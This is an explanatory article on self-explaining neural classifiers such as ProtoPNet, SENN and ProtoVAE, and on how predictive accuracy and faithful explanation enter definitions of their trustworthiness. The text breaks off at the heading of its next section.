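# Predictive accuracy and faithful explanation in the trustworthiness of self-explaining classifiers

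## What is a self-explaining classifier?

A self-explaining classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories and gives reasons for each decision, where the reasons are part of the calculation that produced the decision. For example, a model that classifies bird photographs might label a picture "clay-colored sparrow" and show which patches of the picture resembled which patches of the sparrow photographs in its training set. Researchers began building such models from neural networks in the late 2010s, intending them for settings such as medicine, criminal justice and finance.

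A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples whose classes they know, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match those classes. They then test it on new examples, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Modern image classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers.

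In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. A person can read every number in a network and still have no idea why it classified a photograph as a sparrow.

### Explaining afterwards and explaining from within

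The more common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes one widely used method, LIME. LIME starts from one decision and feeds the black box many variants of the same input (for a photograph, copies with some regions blacked out). It then fits a simple model to the black box's outputs and uses that model's weights as the explanation. Other methods draw a relevance map, a picture that marks how much each pixel contributed to a score.

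Rudin objects to explanations like LIME's because they are second models, which can reach the same answers as the original in a different way. For example, most programs that predict whether someone leaving prison will be rearrested use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would misunderstand the original calculation. Rudin also objects to relevance maps, which need no second model, because they show where in the picture the evidence was but not how the network used it. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", both drawn for the same photograph, look essentially alike.

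A self-explaining classifier explains its predictions without a second model. The idea is old for small models. A decision tree, for example, is a series of simple tests that a reader can follow, so, as Phillips and colleagues put it, the model itself is the explanation. Trees work well when someone has already defined meaningful features, but a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. Researchers who want a neural network's ability to find patterns therefore keep the network and build into it a stage that people can read. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these designs as networks that deliver an explanation together with the prediction, without a separate explainer. Other names for them include "self-explainable", "inherently interpretable", "explainable by design" and "ante-hoc".

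Researchers measure how much the readable stage reduces accuracy by comparing the classifier with its black-box counterpart, an ordinary network with the same input-processing part but no components for producing explanations.

### Inside a prototype classifier

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. Many later designs are variations on ProtoPNet.

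A photograph first goes through the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. ProtoPNet's encoder is a standard image network with two small extra layers. It takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding its own list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (the developers chose the length by testing). Each cell corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph, and its numbers act as that region's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. If training goes well, regions that look alike in ways that matter for telling birds apart end up close together in that space.

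A prototype is a learned point in the same space that stands for a typical example or part of a class. ProtoPNet has ten per species, 2,000 in all; one might stand for the head of a clay-colored sparrow and another for its wing bars. Training rewards the network when each photograph has some cell near a prototype of its own species, and when its cells are far from the prototypes of other species. Training also periodically moves every prototype onto the nearest cell from a training photograph of the right species. Each prototype is then the embedding of a piece of a real photograph, and the developers can display that piece.

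When a new photograph arrives, the network measures the distance from each prototype to each of the 49 cells and converts the distances into similarity scores. It keeps only the highest score for each prototype, which amounts to finding the best match anywhere in the picture. The conversion follows this formula, in which d is the distance and log is the natural logarithm:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

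The constant ε is a small number between 0 and 1 that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a near prototype with d² = 0.1 gives a fraction of 1.1/0.1001, or about 10.99, and the score is the logarithm of that fraction, about 2.40. A far prototype with d² = 4 gives 5/4.0001 and a score of about 0.22. A perfect match scores about 9.21, the highest value possible with this ε. As distance grows, the score approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a prototype that resembles nothing in the photograph adds almost nothing to any class.

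Later papers still use the formula. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) adopted it for their own classifier in *ProtoVAE*, and *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses it outside image recognition. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares it with alternatives such as cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as vectors and measures how closely their directions match, regardless of length.

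The last component is a linear layer. For each class, it multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these totals into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. In ProtoPNet, the weight between a prototype and its own species starts at 1, and its weight for any other species starts at −0.5.

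Suppose a classifier has two species and one prototype for each. An image is close to the sparrow prototype, with a similarity score of 2.40, and far from the wren prototype, with a score of 0.22. Each species' total is its own score minus half of the other's, which gives 2.29 for the sparrow and −0.98 for the wren. The softmax turns these totals into a probability of about 96% for the sparrow. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights toward zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a wren because it does not look like a sparrow". If those weights reach zero, the totals are 2.40 and 0.22, and the sparrow's probability drops to about 90%. So a person who wants to follow a decision needs the weights as well as the similarity scores.

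Chen and colleagues also work through a real photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype for that species matched the bird's head with a score of 6.499, and another matched its wing with 4.392. If ε was 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012, far closer than the near prototype in the toy case. The network added up the weighted prototype scores for each species and identified the bird correctly. Anyone with the scores and weights could redo this last step on paper, but not the step before it, in which the encoder turned pixels into 49 lists of numbers. A prototype classifier is therefore readable only from the embedding onward, and everything before that is as opaque as in any other deep network.

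*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) divides prototypical self-explainable models into four parts, any of which designers can swap: an encoder, a set of prototypes, a similarity function and a transparent final classifier. The paper's method, KMEx, takes a trained network and leaves its encoder unchanged. It finds prototypes with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around central ones, and gives each new input the class of its nearest prototype. Leaving the encoder unchanged has become attractive now that large general-purpose vision models are available. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adds a small interpretable adapter to one such model, DINOv2, and keeps the model's own weights frozen. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) also uses a frozen model, for gastrointestinal images.

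### Global and local explanations

A prototype classifier offers two kinds of explanation, with different uses. The global explanation is a set of pictures of the prototypes. It shows what the classifier has learned overall and is the same for every input. In ProtoPNet, the pictures are patches of training photographs. ProtoVAE makes them with a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into an image, so its prototypes need not match any training example. A developer can use the global explanation to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. For example, some of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background instead of birds, and its developers describe an automatic way to remove them.

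The local explanation shows which prototypes matched a single input, such as a photograph, how strongly, and where. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) words one of ProtoPNet's local explanations roughly like this: this bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like that typical sparrow head and its wing bars look like those typical wing bars. Someone who disputes a particular decision wants this kind of explanation.

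In both ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE, the score in a local explanation is part of the prediction, but the map of where the score came from is added afterward. ProtoPNet makes its map by stretching the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph. ProtoVAE uses a post-hoc technique to trace the score back through the encoder to the pixels. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the maps of ProtoPNet and its descendants mislead viewers about location.

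Prototypes are one kind of concept, which here means any intermediate unit that the classifier works with and shows to the user. Other self-explaining designs use other units:

- A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have names for, such as wing colour, and then computes the class from those attributes.
- A rationale model selects a small part of the input, for instance a few words of a film review, and classifies on the basis of that part.
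- Some graph networks, which process data made of nodes and links such as molecules, pick out a subgraph and base the prediction on it.
- Language models can state reasons in ordinary sentences, although *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that the ability to describe their own internal workings is not always present without extra training.

### Trust and trustworthiness

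Papers on self-explaining classifiers often name trust as their goal, but the word can refer to either trust or trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude someone has, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted, so people can distrust a trustworthy system or trust one that isn't.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the distinction to AI. On their account, a model is trustworthy only with respect to a stated "contract" that it is capable of keeping, for example that it will classify a certain kind of medical sample correctly. A user's trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this, at least in principle, by making the model worse and checking whether the trust declines. Their example of unwarranted trust is a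 user who trusts a program because of its polished interface, and would still trust it if its predictions were ruined. A neat row of matching bird heads might well win a user's trust in the same way, which is one reason to ask how the model produces it.

On the same account, warranted trust can come from two sources. A patient may trust a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, or because the doctor gives good reasons, citing respectable studies. A classifier's accuracy on test examples is like the doctor's record, and a self-explaining classifier also gives reasons. But those reasons support warranted trust only if they are the real ones. Jacovi and colleagues require that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and find it agreeable. Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of a decision. A classifier can identify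 a bird correctly but misreport how it did so, or accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer.

*Update Opacity* (2026) notes that European policy and related standards count privacy, accountability and human oversight among the marks of trustworthy AI. Research on self-explaining classifiers mostly uses a narrower definition. Gautam and colleagues, for example, require accuracy on a par with the black-box counterpart and explanations that are robust and faithful. Accuracy is by far the easiest of these to measure, while an explanation can look convincing without being faithful.

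## Which properties make up its trustworthiness?

The narrow definition of trustworthiness developed from an older list of criteria that kept accuracy separate from the quality of explanations. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced that list for a design called SENN. Later papers added accuracy to the definition, and some of them removed faithfulness.

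### SENN and its criteria

SENN starts from the linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A reader can see what each feature contributed to the total. SENN keeps the sum but changes both of its ingredients. It replaces raw features such as pixels with a small number of concepts, and a neural network chooses new coefficients for every input:

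f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is that concept's coefficient for this input. The explanation is the list of k pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Suppose a digit classifier has two concepts, diagonal strokes and closed loops, and an image contains them to degrees 0.9 and 0.1. If the coefficients for the class "7" are 3 and −2, the score for "7" is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, mostly because of the diagonal stroke.

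The weak point is the network that picks the coefficients. If it can pick anything, two almost identical images might get opposite coefficients, and the tidy sum would be no easier to understand than any other deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the coefficients to change slowly. Around any input x₀ there must be some constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

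for all nearby x. In words, a small change in the concepts may cause only a proportionately small change in the coefficients. Training encourages this with a penalty, and a constant λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then name three criteria for explanations:

- Explicitness: people can understand the explanation immediately.
- Faithfulness: the features or concepts with high relevance scores really are the important ones for the model.
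- Stability, or robustness in later papers: similar inputs get similar explanations.

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" assesses explicitness by eye and proposes numerical measures for faithfulness and stability. In one demonstration of stability, adding a little random noise to an image of a handwritten digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but considerably changed the explanations from several post-hoc methods. Another compared two criminal defendants whose records differed only in whether they were listed as African American. SENN's explanations for the two were more alike when it was trained with the stability penalty.

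Stability can conflict with faithfulness, though. If a model treats those two people differently, a faithful explanation has to show it, and an explanation that stays the same would hide discrimination. SENN avoids this conflict because its penalty applies to the coefficients that produce the prediction, so it smooths the model along with the explanation. A post-hoc method that smoothed only the explanation would still face the conflict.

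The paper has three more criteria for the concepts. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, so SENN trains a decoder to rebuild the input from them. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent the input, so SENN penalizes the use of many concepts at once. Grounding means that a person can readily interpret each concept, so SENN displays the training examples in which each one is strongest. Some other papers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but here it refers only to how well the concepts preserve the input.

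Neither list includes accuracy, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did check it "first and foremost". They confirmed that SENN performed on par with comparable networks without its interpretable structure, then turned to the explanations. In one of their examples, SENN classified a photograph of a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer", which gives a developer a plausible account of the mistake.

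### The definitions of 2022

In the ProtoVAE paper, also from NeurIPS, Gautam and colleagues complained that the field had no concise definition of a self-explaining classifier, which made the models hard to compare. They proposed three properties as prerequisites:

- A model is transparent if (i) it uses its concepts to perform the task without relying on a complex black box, and (ii) people can view the concepts in the input space, for instance as pictures.
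- A model is diverse if its concepts represent non-overlapping information in the embedding space.
- A model is trustworthy if (i) its performance matches that of the closest black-box counterpart, (ii) its explanations are robust, and (iii) its explanations represent "the real contribution of the input features to the prediction".

Most of SENN's criteria remain here under new headings. Grounding is now part of transparency, and faithfulness and stability are part of trustworthiness. The main change is that trustworthiness now also requires accuracy, which SENN's developers had checked before evaluating the explanations. Under the new definition, a classifier that explains itself perfectly but predicts worse than its counterpart is not trustworthy.

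The accuracy condition doesn't specify how small the accuracy gap must be for a classifier to "match" the closest black box, or which black box counts as "closest". For ProtoVAE, Gautam and colleagues used the same encoder followed by an ordinary linear classifier, trained without the extra terms that make ProtoVAE explainable. That is a sensible choice, but it only tests accuracy relative to that black box, and a small self-explaining classifier can match a small black box while being far less accurate than the best model available.

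The condition on real contribution is the hardest to meet because it concerns input features, which in an image are pixels. A prototype classifier is readable only after the encoder, so its final layer does not satisfy this condition, and the relevance maps need separate testing.

### Which models satisfied them

Gautam and colleagues used the definitions to sort six models, three of them new here. TesNet is an extension of ProtoPNet with extra training terms for diversity. SITE generates its prototypes afresh from each input, so it can explain single predictions but has no fixed set of prototypes to show. FLINT trains a second network, the interpreter, alongside the main predictor, and Gautam and colleagues assessed the interpreter. Their verdicts were as follows:

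| Model | Transparent | Diverse | Trustworthy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | Partly | Yes | Yes | All at once |
| ProtoPNet | Yes | No | No | In alternating stages |
| TesNet | Yes | Yes | No | In alternating stages |
| SITE | No | Yes | Yes | All at once |
| FLINT | Partly | Yes | No | All at once |
| ProtoVAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | All at once |

"Partly" means that people cannot view the concepts directly and must look at the nearest training examples instead. ProtoVAE, the paper's own model, is the only one that meets every criterion.

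The trustworthiness column is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements. SENN passes, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 7.6 percentage points below that of the black box. FLINT was more accurate than SENN on four of the five datasets, yet it fails. The stated reason is that FLINT's interpreter does not reproduce its predictor perfectly. That is a reasonable worry, but agreement between the two networks is not one of the three conditions.

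The evidence on explanations is even thinner, because the numerical tests of them in the main paper cover only ProtoVAE and ProtoPNet. The other four verdicts must rest on something else, such as the models' designs or what their developers reported. Readers also cannot tell from a single "no" which condition failed. ProtoPNet and TesNet fail mainly because fixing prototypes to pieces of training images reduced their accuracy. A user might accept that loss but would be much less willing to accept an explanation that misrepresents the decision, and the table uses "no" for both.

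### How the wording changed

Papers that adopted the 2022 definitions have restated them in different ways. Each of the three papers below shares at least one author with the ProtoVAE paper, so the differences aren't a dispute between rival schools.

Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, kept all three conditions nearly word for word. Their model, PanVAE, is a version of ProtoVAE that spreads its prototypes more widely across the data, and most of their experiments concern diversity. For trustworthiness they reported only accuracy. PanVAE did about as well as ProtoVAE on four datasets, and they concluded that this "underlines the trustworthiness of PanVAE". But the comparison includes no black box, so it supports accuracy parity only if ProtoVAE had already achieved it. On QuickDraw, a dataset of simple sketches, PanVAE reached 85.5%, while the black box in the ProtoVAE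 paper had reached 86.7%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap may mean little, but a black-box baseline would have settled the matter. The accuracy results also have no bearing on the other two conditions, robustness and real contribution.

In the KMEx paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, Gautam and colleagues redefined faithfulness. They call a self-explaining classifier faithful if its accuracy and explanations match those of its black-box counterpart. They add that explanations should be robust and reflect the important features of the input "with respect to the downstream task".

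Matching the black box was a sensible goal for Gautam and colleagues, because a developer who uses KMEx to convert a trained network will want to know whether the result still behaves like the original. They compared relevance maps from the two models, using a score that is zero when the maps are identical. On seven datasets, KMEx scored between about 0.09 and 0.72, and ProtoPNet between about 0.75 and 4.79. They expected KMEx to do well, since most of the calculation behind both maps happens in an encoder that KMEx shares with the original network.

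But agreement with the black box is not the same as faithfulness in the older sense. ProtoPNet, for example, learns its own encoder and may come to rely on different parts of a photograph than the black box does. If so, accurate explanations of the two models should differ, and the comparison would penalize ProtoPNet for that difference. Two models can also produce the same misleading map and receive a perfect score of zero.

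The phrase about the downstream task introduces a different problem. A classifier might recognize sparrows partly by the branches behind them. A relevance map that is faithful under the 2022 definition would mark the branches, because they contributed to the prediction. But the features that matter for telling birds apart are on the bird, so under the 2024 wording this map could count as a bad explanation, even though it would alert a developer to the fault. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis on how to verify explanations, warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the correct reasons for solving a task, which do not depend on how any particular model decides.

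The largest change came in June 2026, when *ProtoX-AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the prototype approach to detect abnormal patterns in time series, such as records of water flow at night. The model trains only on normal series. It makes copies altered in several ways, for instance to imitate a leak, and learns to identify the alteration in each. If it classifies a new, unaltered series as altered, it flags the series as suspicious. The explanation is a drawing of the prototype nearest to the new series.

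Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues cite the ProtoVAE paper for their definition of trustworthiness, but they keep only two conditions, performance comparable to a black box and similar explanations for similar inputs. They omit the condition that explanations reflect real contributions to the prediction. They base their case for robustness on how training organizes the embedding space, and they evaluate explanations by inspecting them and measuring the distance between each series and its assigned prototype. A short distance shows that the prototype resembles the input, but not that it decided the outcome, because the classifier weighs the similarities to all the prototypes. ProtoX-AD therefore counts as trustworthy under their definition without any test of faithfulness.

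Its accuracy condition is also looser. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues call the model trustworthy because its performance is "competitive", which is a weaker requirement than matching the black box. On one of two sets of temperature records, ProtoX-AD scored 91.5 on a measure of how well a model separates abnormal series from normal ones, while its black-box counterpart scored 97.5, a drop they acknowledge. On the water data, ProtoX-AD did slightly better than its counterpart in every setting, so "competitive" may be a fair summary of the mixed results.

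The condition on real contribution matters because a transparent design evidently does not guarantee faithfulness. Hassanpour, Vosoughi and colleagues (2025) examined language models that make decisions by comparing texts with prototypes, and found that, despite their transparent design, their explanations do not accurately reflect how the models reach their decisions.

### One verdict, five axes or a single score

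The 2022 definition joins its conditions with "and", so a model has to meet all of them, and high accuracy cannot make up for an unfaithful explanation. This matters because accuracy parity can be very easy to achieve. Boubekki and Clemmensen, in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, point out that a standard image network can be reinterpreted mathematically as a self-explaining classifier. It then automatically matches its black-box counterpart in accuracy, because the two are the same network. If parity were enough, this network would count as trustworthy even though its built-in prototypes do not represent the data accurately on their own.

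A strict "and" also means that a model's trustworthiness is unknown if, for example, it passes on accuracy and robustness but nobody has tested its faithfulness. The papers on PanVAE and ProtoX-AD instead conclude that their models are trustworthy.

The strict rule has drawbacks too. Accuracy, robustness and faithfulness come in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold for each, and the definition doesn't give any. The rule also doesn't account for how badly a model fails. A classifier that explains itself perfectly but is one point less accurate than its counterpart gets the same "no" as one whose explanations are worthless.

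Gautam and colleagues took another approach in the KMEx paper. They used a radar plot, in which each property has its own axis from a common center and a line joins a model's results into a polygon. The five axes are transparency, agreement with the black box in accuracy, agreement with it in explanations, robustness of explanations, and diversity, with each result averaged over the datasets. They say the plot is meant to show the consequences of design choices, not to rank models, since some applications may need robust explanations more than diverse prototypes. ProtoPNet, for instance, does well on accuracy and robustness but poorly on diversity and transparency, partly because many of its prototypes are never the best match for any training image.

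The axis for faithful explanations shows agreement with the black box. The axis for robustness comes from a test that replaces the least relevant pixels with noise and tracks the predicted probability. This is closer to a test of whether the relevance map identified the right pixels, so the evidence on faithfulness in its original sense appears under robustness. No axis measures robustness in its original sense, which is that similar inputs get similar explanations.

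The plot also doesn't entirely avoid ranking the models. Gautam and colleagues set the axes so that a larger area is better, and remark that FLINT has the smallest. Area is a poor summary because it depends on which axes are neighbors. Suppose a model scores 1 on two axes and 0.2 on the other three. If its two good axes are side by side, the polygon has an area of about 0.70. If another axis separates them, the area falls to about 0.40 with the same scores. Area also depends on the scale of each axis. The center of the accuracy axis stands for a deficit of five percentage points, so a model four points behind sits a fifth of the way out. If the center stood for ten points, the same model would sit three-fifths of the way out.

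Some researchers explicitly merge the properties into a single score. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compared ways to do this for language models, using published ratings on characteristics such as privacy, fairness and robustness. Different properties matter for self-explaining classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same. The simplest methods take an average or a weighted sum. In one set of eight models, changing only the weights changed the ranking. GPT-4 came first with 71.9 points and Llama-2 third with 69.7 when the weights favored robustness, but Llama-2 came first with 75.8 and GPT-4 third with 63.6 when the weights favored avoiding toxic language.

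A weighted sum also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another, which the 2022 definition rules out. On a scale from 0 to 1, a hypothetical classifier A might score 1.0 for accuracy, 0.9 for robustness and 0.2 for faithfulness, while classifier B scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7. If accuracy counts double, A scores about 0.78 and ranks above B, even though its explanations have little to do with its decisions. A rule that required at least 0.6 on every property would reject A and accept B.

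Steinle prefers a method that does not depend on one set of weights. The method randomly draws thousands of sets, finds the winning model for each, and scores every model by its share of wins. Users can make the draw favor the characteristics that matter most. The result is easy to interpret, but a model gets no credit for coming second. In a larger comparison of 21 models, Ernie had the second-highest average, 75.1%, but its share of wins rounded to zero. Steinle acknowledges that the method may be unfair to frequent runners-up. A model's score also depends on which other models are compared.

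Another method uses no weights and discards a model only if some other model beats it on every characteristic. This keeps all the trade-offs visible, but it eliminated only one of the eight language models. Steinle counts that as a failure, and it is one for someone who has to pick a model now. But a list of separate results is more useful than any of the scores for finding out whether a classifier's explanations are faithful.

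Reporting each property separately can still hide problems, because each result is usually an average over many inputs. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that researchers should study the properties of trustworthy AI together, since efforts to improve one often damage another. In one of the paper's examples, explanations are more faithful for some groups of people than for others. Such explanations could be faithful on average and still mislead most of the people in a small group.

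Accuracy might also work better as an entry requirement than as one property among several. Steinle attributes a similar view to NIST, which treats reasonable performance as a precondition for the other properties to matter, and SENN's developers followed much the same order. Once a model meets an entry requirement, extra accuracy does not make it more trustworthy. Likewise, under the 2022 definition, a classifier that beats its black-box counterpart is no more trustworthy than one that equals it. On the radar plot, however, a model that beats the black box extends beyond the outer circle, and the extra accuracy enlarges its polygon.

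## Why should accuracy count as a reason for trust?

A definition can make accuracy a condition of trustworthiness without showing why it should be one. Researchers have offered, or at least relied on, three arguments. The first is that we can't learn anything reliable about the world from an explanation of an inaccurate model. The second is that a user who loses no accuracy gets the explanation without giving anything up. The third is that a record of correct predictions is itself a reason to rely on a model. These arguments support different conclusions, and none shows that an accurate classifier's explanations are faithful.

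### Learning about the world from a model

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Definitions, Methods, and Applications*, are interested in models as a source of knowledge. For instance, a biologist might train a model to predict which stretches of DNA are active, then examine it to find out which proteins matter. This can go wrong if the model fits the data badly (low predictive accuracy) or if the explanation misdescribes what the model has learned (low descriptive accuracy). Descriptive accuracy is essentially the same as faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy interpretation needs both kinds of accuracy.

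Suppose smoking causes a disease and coffee does not, but smokers drink more coffee. A poor model might rely on coffee to predict the disease. A perfectly faithful explanation of that model would list coffee as the main factor, and a reader who wanted to know about the disease would wrongly conclude that coffee causes it. If a better model relied on smoking but its explanation listed coffee, the reader would draw the same wrong conclusion.

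The statistician Leo Breiman made the case for predictive accuracy in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), where he pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Conclusions drawn from a model are about the model's mechanism, so they apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. The obvious way to check is to compare the model's predictions with known outcomes.

One of Breiman's examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable a weight, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But a logistic regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest, which takes a vote among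 many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time and pointed to variables 12 and 17. Either of these alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. The logistic regression was easy to read but misleading about which variables mattered, and its low accuracy was a sign of this.

This is a single small dataset. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, looked for the same pattern in 25 two-class datasets from fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. They made models less accurate by training them on less data. For each amount of data, they drew 200 random samples, trained a model on each, and ranked the input features by importance. They repeated this for eight combinations of model and explanation method. Some combinations used the model's own weights, and others used post-hoc methods such as LIME or SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

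Liu and Udell scored the rankings in two ways. Their stability score compares every pair of rankings by counting the swaps needed to turn one into the other, with swaps near the top counting more. It is 1 if all the rankings agree and 0 if they are opposites. The other score is the share of runs that produced the most common top three features, which sets an upper limit on how often the method finds the true top three. If 60% of the runs produce the same top three, at most 60% can be right, or at most 40% if that top three is wrong.

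They then sorted the models into three bands by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size: 0.5 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1. On average, more accurate models had better explanations, both of single predictions and of the whole model. In the highest band, the best explanations of whole models came from the simplest method, reading the weights of a logistic regression.

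This supports Breiman's claim, but the evidence has limits. Both scores measure whether repeated runs agree, and the runs can agree on something false. Smaller training sets may also directly make rankings less consistent, regardless of their effect on accuracy. None of the eight combinations involved a neural network, let alone a self-explaining one.

The argument is also too narrow to support the 2022 definition, because it applies only to people who want to learn about the disease or the DNA. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about the model, and if the model is bad, they need a faithful explanation of it in order to complain. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when auditing a model, for example for fairness.

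The argument also does not lead to accuracy parity. If a self-explaining classifier and its black-box counterpart are both right 60% of the time on a two-class problem, they have parity, but one can still learn little about the world from the self-explaining classifier.

### Explanation at no cost

Parity in accuracy makes more sense as a response to the worry that explanations reduce accuracy. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test examples and a forest 3.4%. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterward, so his argument for accuracy also supported using black boxes.

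In medicine, choosing a less accurate model could do serious harm. If a hospital classifies 10,000 scans with a readable model that is right 93% of the time instead of a black box that is right 95% of the time, it makes 200 more mistakes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". This objection doesn't apply to a self-explaining classifier that is as accurate as the black box, because using it doesn't reduce the number of correct diagnoses. Experiments have to establish whether real classifiers can match that accuracy.

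But a reason to choose one model over another isn't necessarily a reason to trust either. Parity in accuracy shows that adding the explanation didn't lower average accuracy, but the explanation can still be false. A doctor might be better off with no explanation than with one that gives the wrong reasons for a diagnosis.

A self-explaining classifier that is slightly less accurate than a black box might also be the better choice. Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable systems partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. A diagnostic program that doctors refuse to use helps no patients, however accurate it is. An explanation could also help a doctor catch some of the program's mistakes, and the two together might then do better than the program alone. If so, the relevant comparison is between doctors working with each model, and the models' own accuracy is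 only part of it.

### A record of correct predictions

The most direct argument is that people should trust what has worked. The accuracy condition supports what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is based on a model's observed behavior. The conditions on explanations support what they call intrinsic trust, which is based on the model's reasoning.

Either kind of trust is warranted only if it depends on how trustworthy the model really is. An international panel of experts agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI.

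Extrinsic trust depends on the test as well as the model. Jacovi and colleagues list what a good test requires: the examples must have correct labels and represent the cases the model will meet in use, those cases must not change much over time, and a good score must imply that the model can keep its contract. A test set of photographs taken in summer, for example, is weak evidence of how well a classifier recognizes birds in winter.

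Intrinsic trust also requires the user to already have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A layperson may be able to read a small decision tree for a specialized medical problem and still have no reason to trust it, because they can't tell whether its tests are sensible. They have to rely on the tree's track record or on an expert who has checked its reasoning.

Some philosophers think a track record can give everyone enough reason to trust an algorithm. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the opacity of medical algorithms is less of an obstacle to knowledge than many scholars believe. As an alternative to transparency, they propose computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results if they have good evidence that it is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it reached them.

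The history of medicine makes it plausible that accuracy can be a reason for trust even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most had a plausible theory behind them. Requiring an explanation can therefore lead doctors to choose a treatment with a convincing theory over one with better results.

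If reliability is enough, though, an accurate self-explaining classifier would deserve just as much reliance even if its explanations were worthless, because its test results alone would justify it. This view supports the accuracy condition but makes the other two unnecessary, at least for someone who only wants correct predictions.

Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability settles what a doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing that a treatment will prolong a patient's life, but whether to give the treatment also depends on what the patient wants. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between justified belief and justified action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that some of their critics'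 most prominent worries were about the merits of computational reliabilism.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

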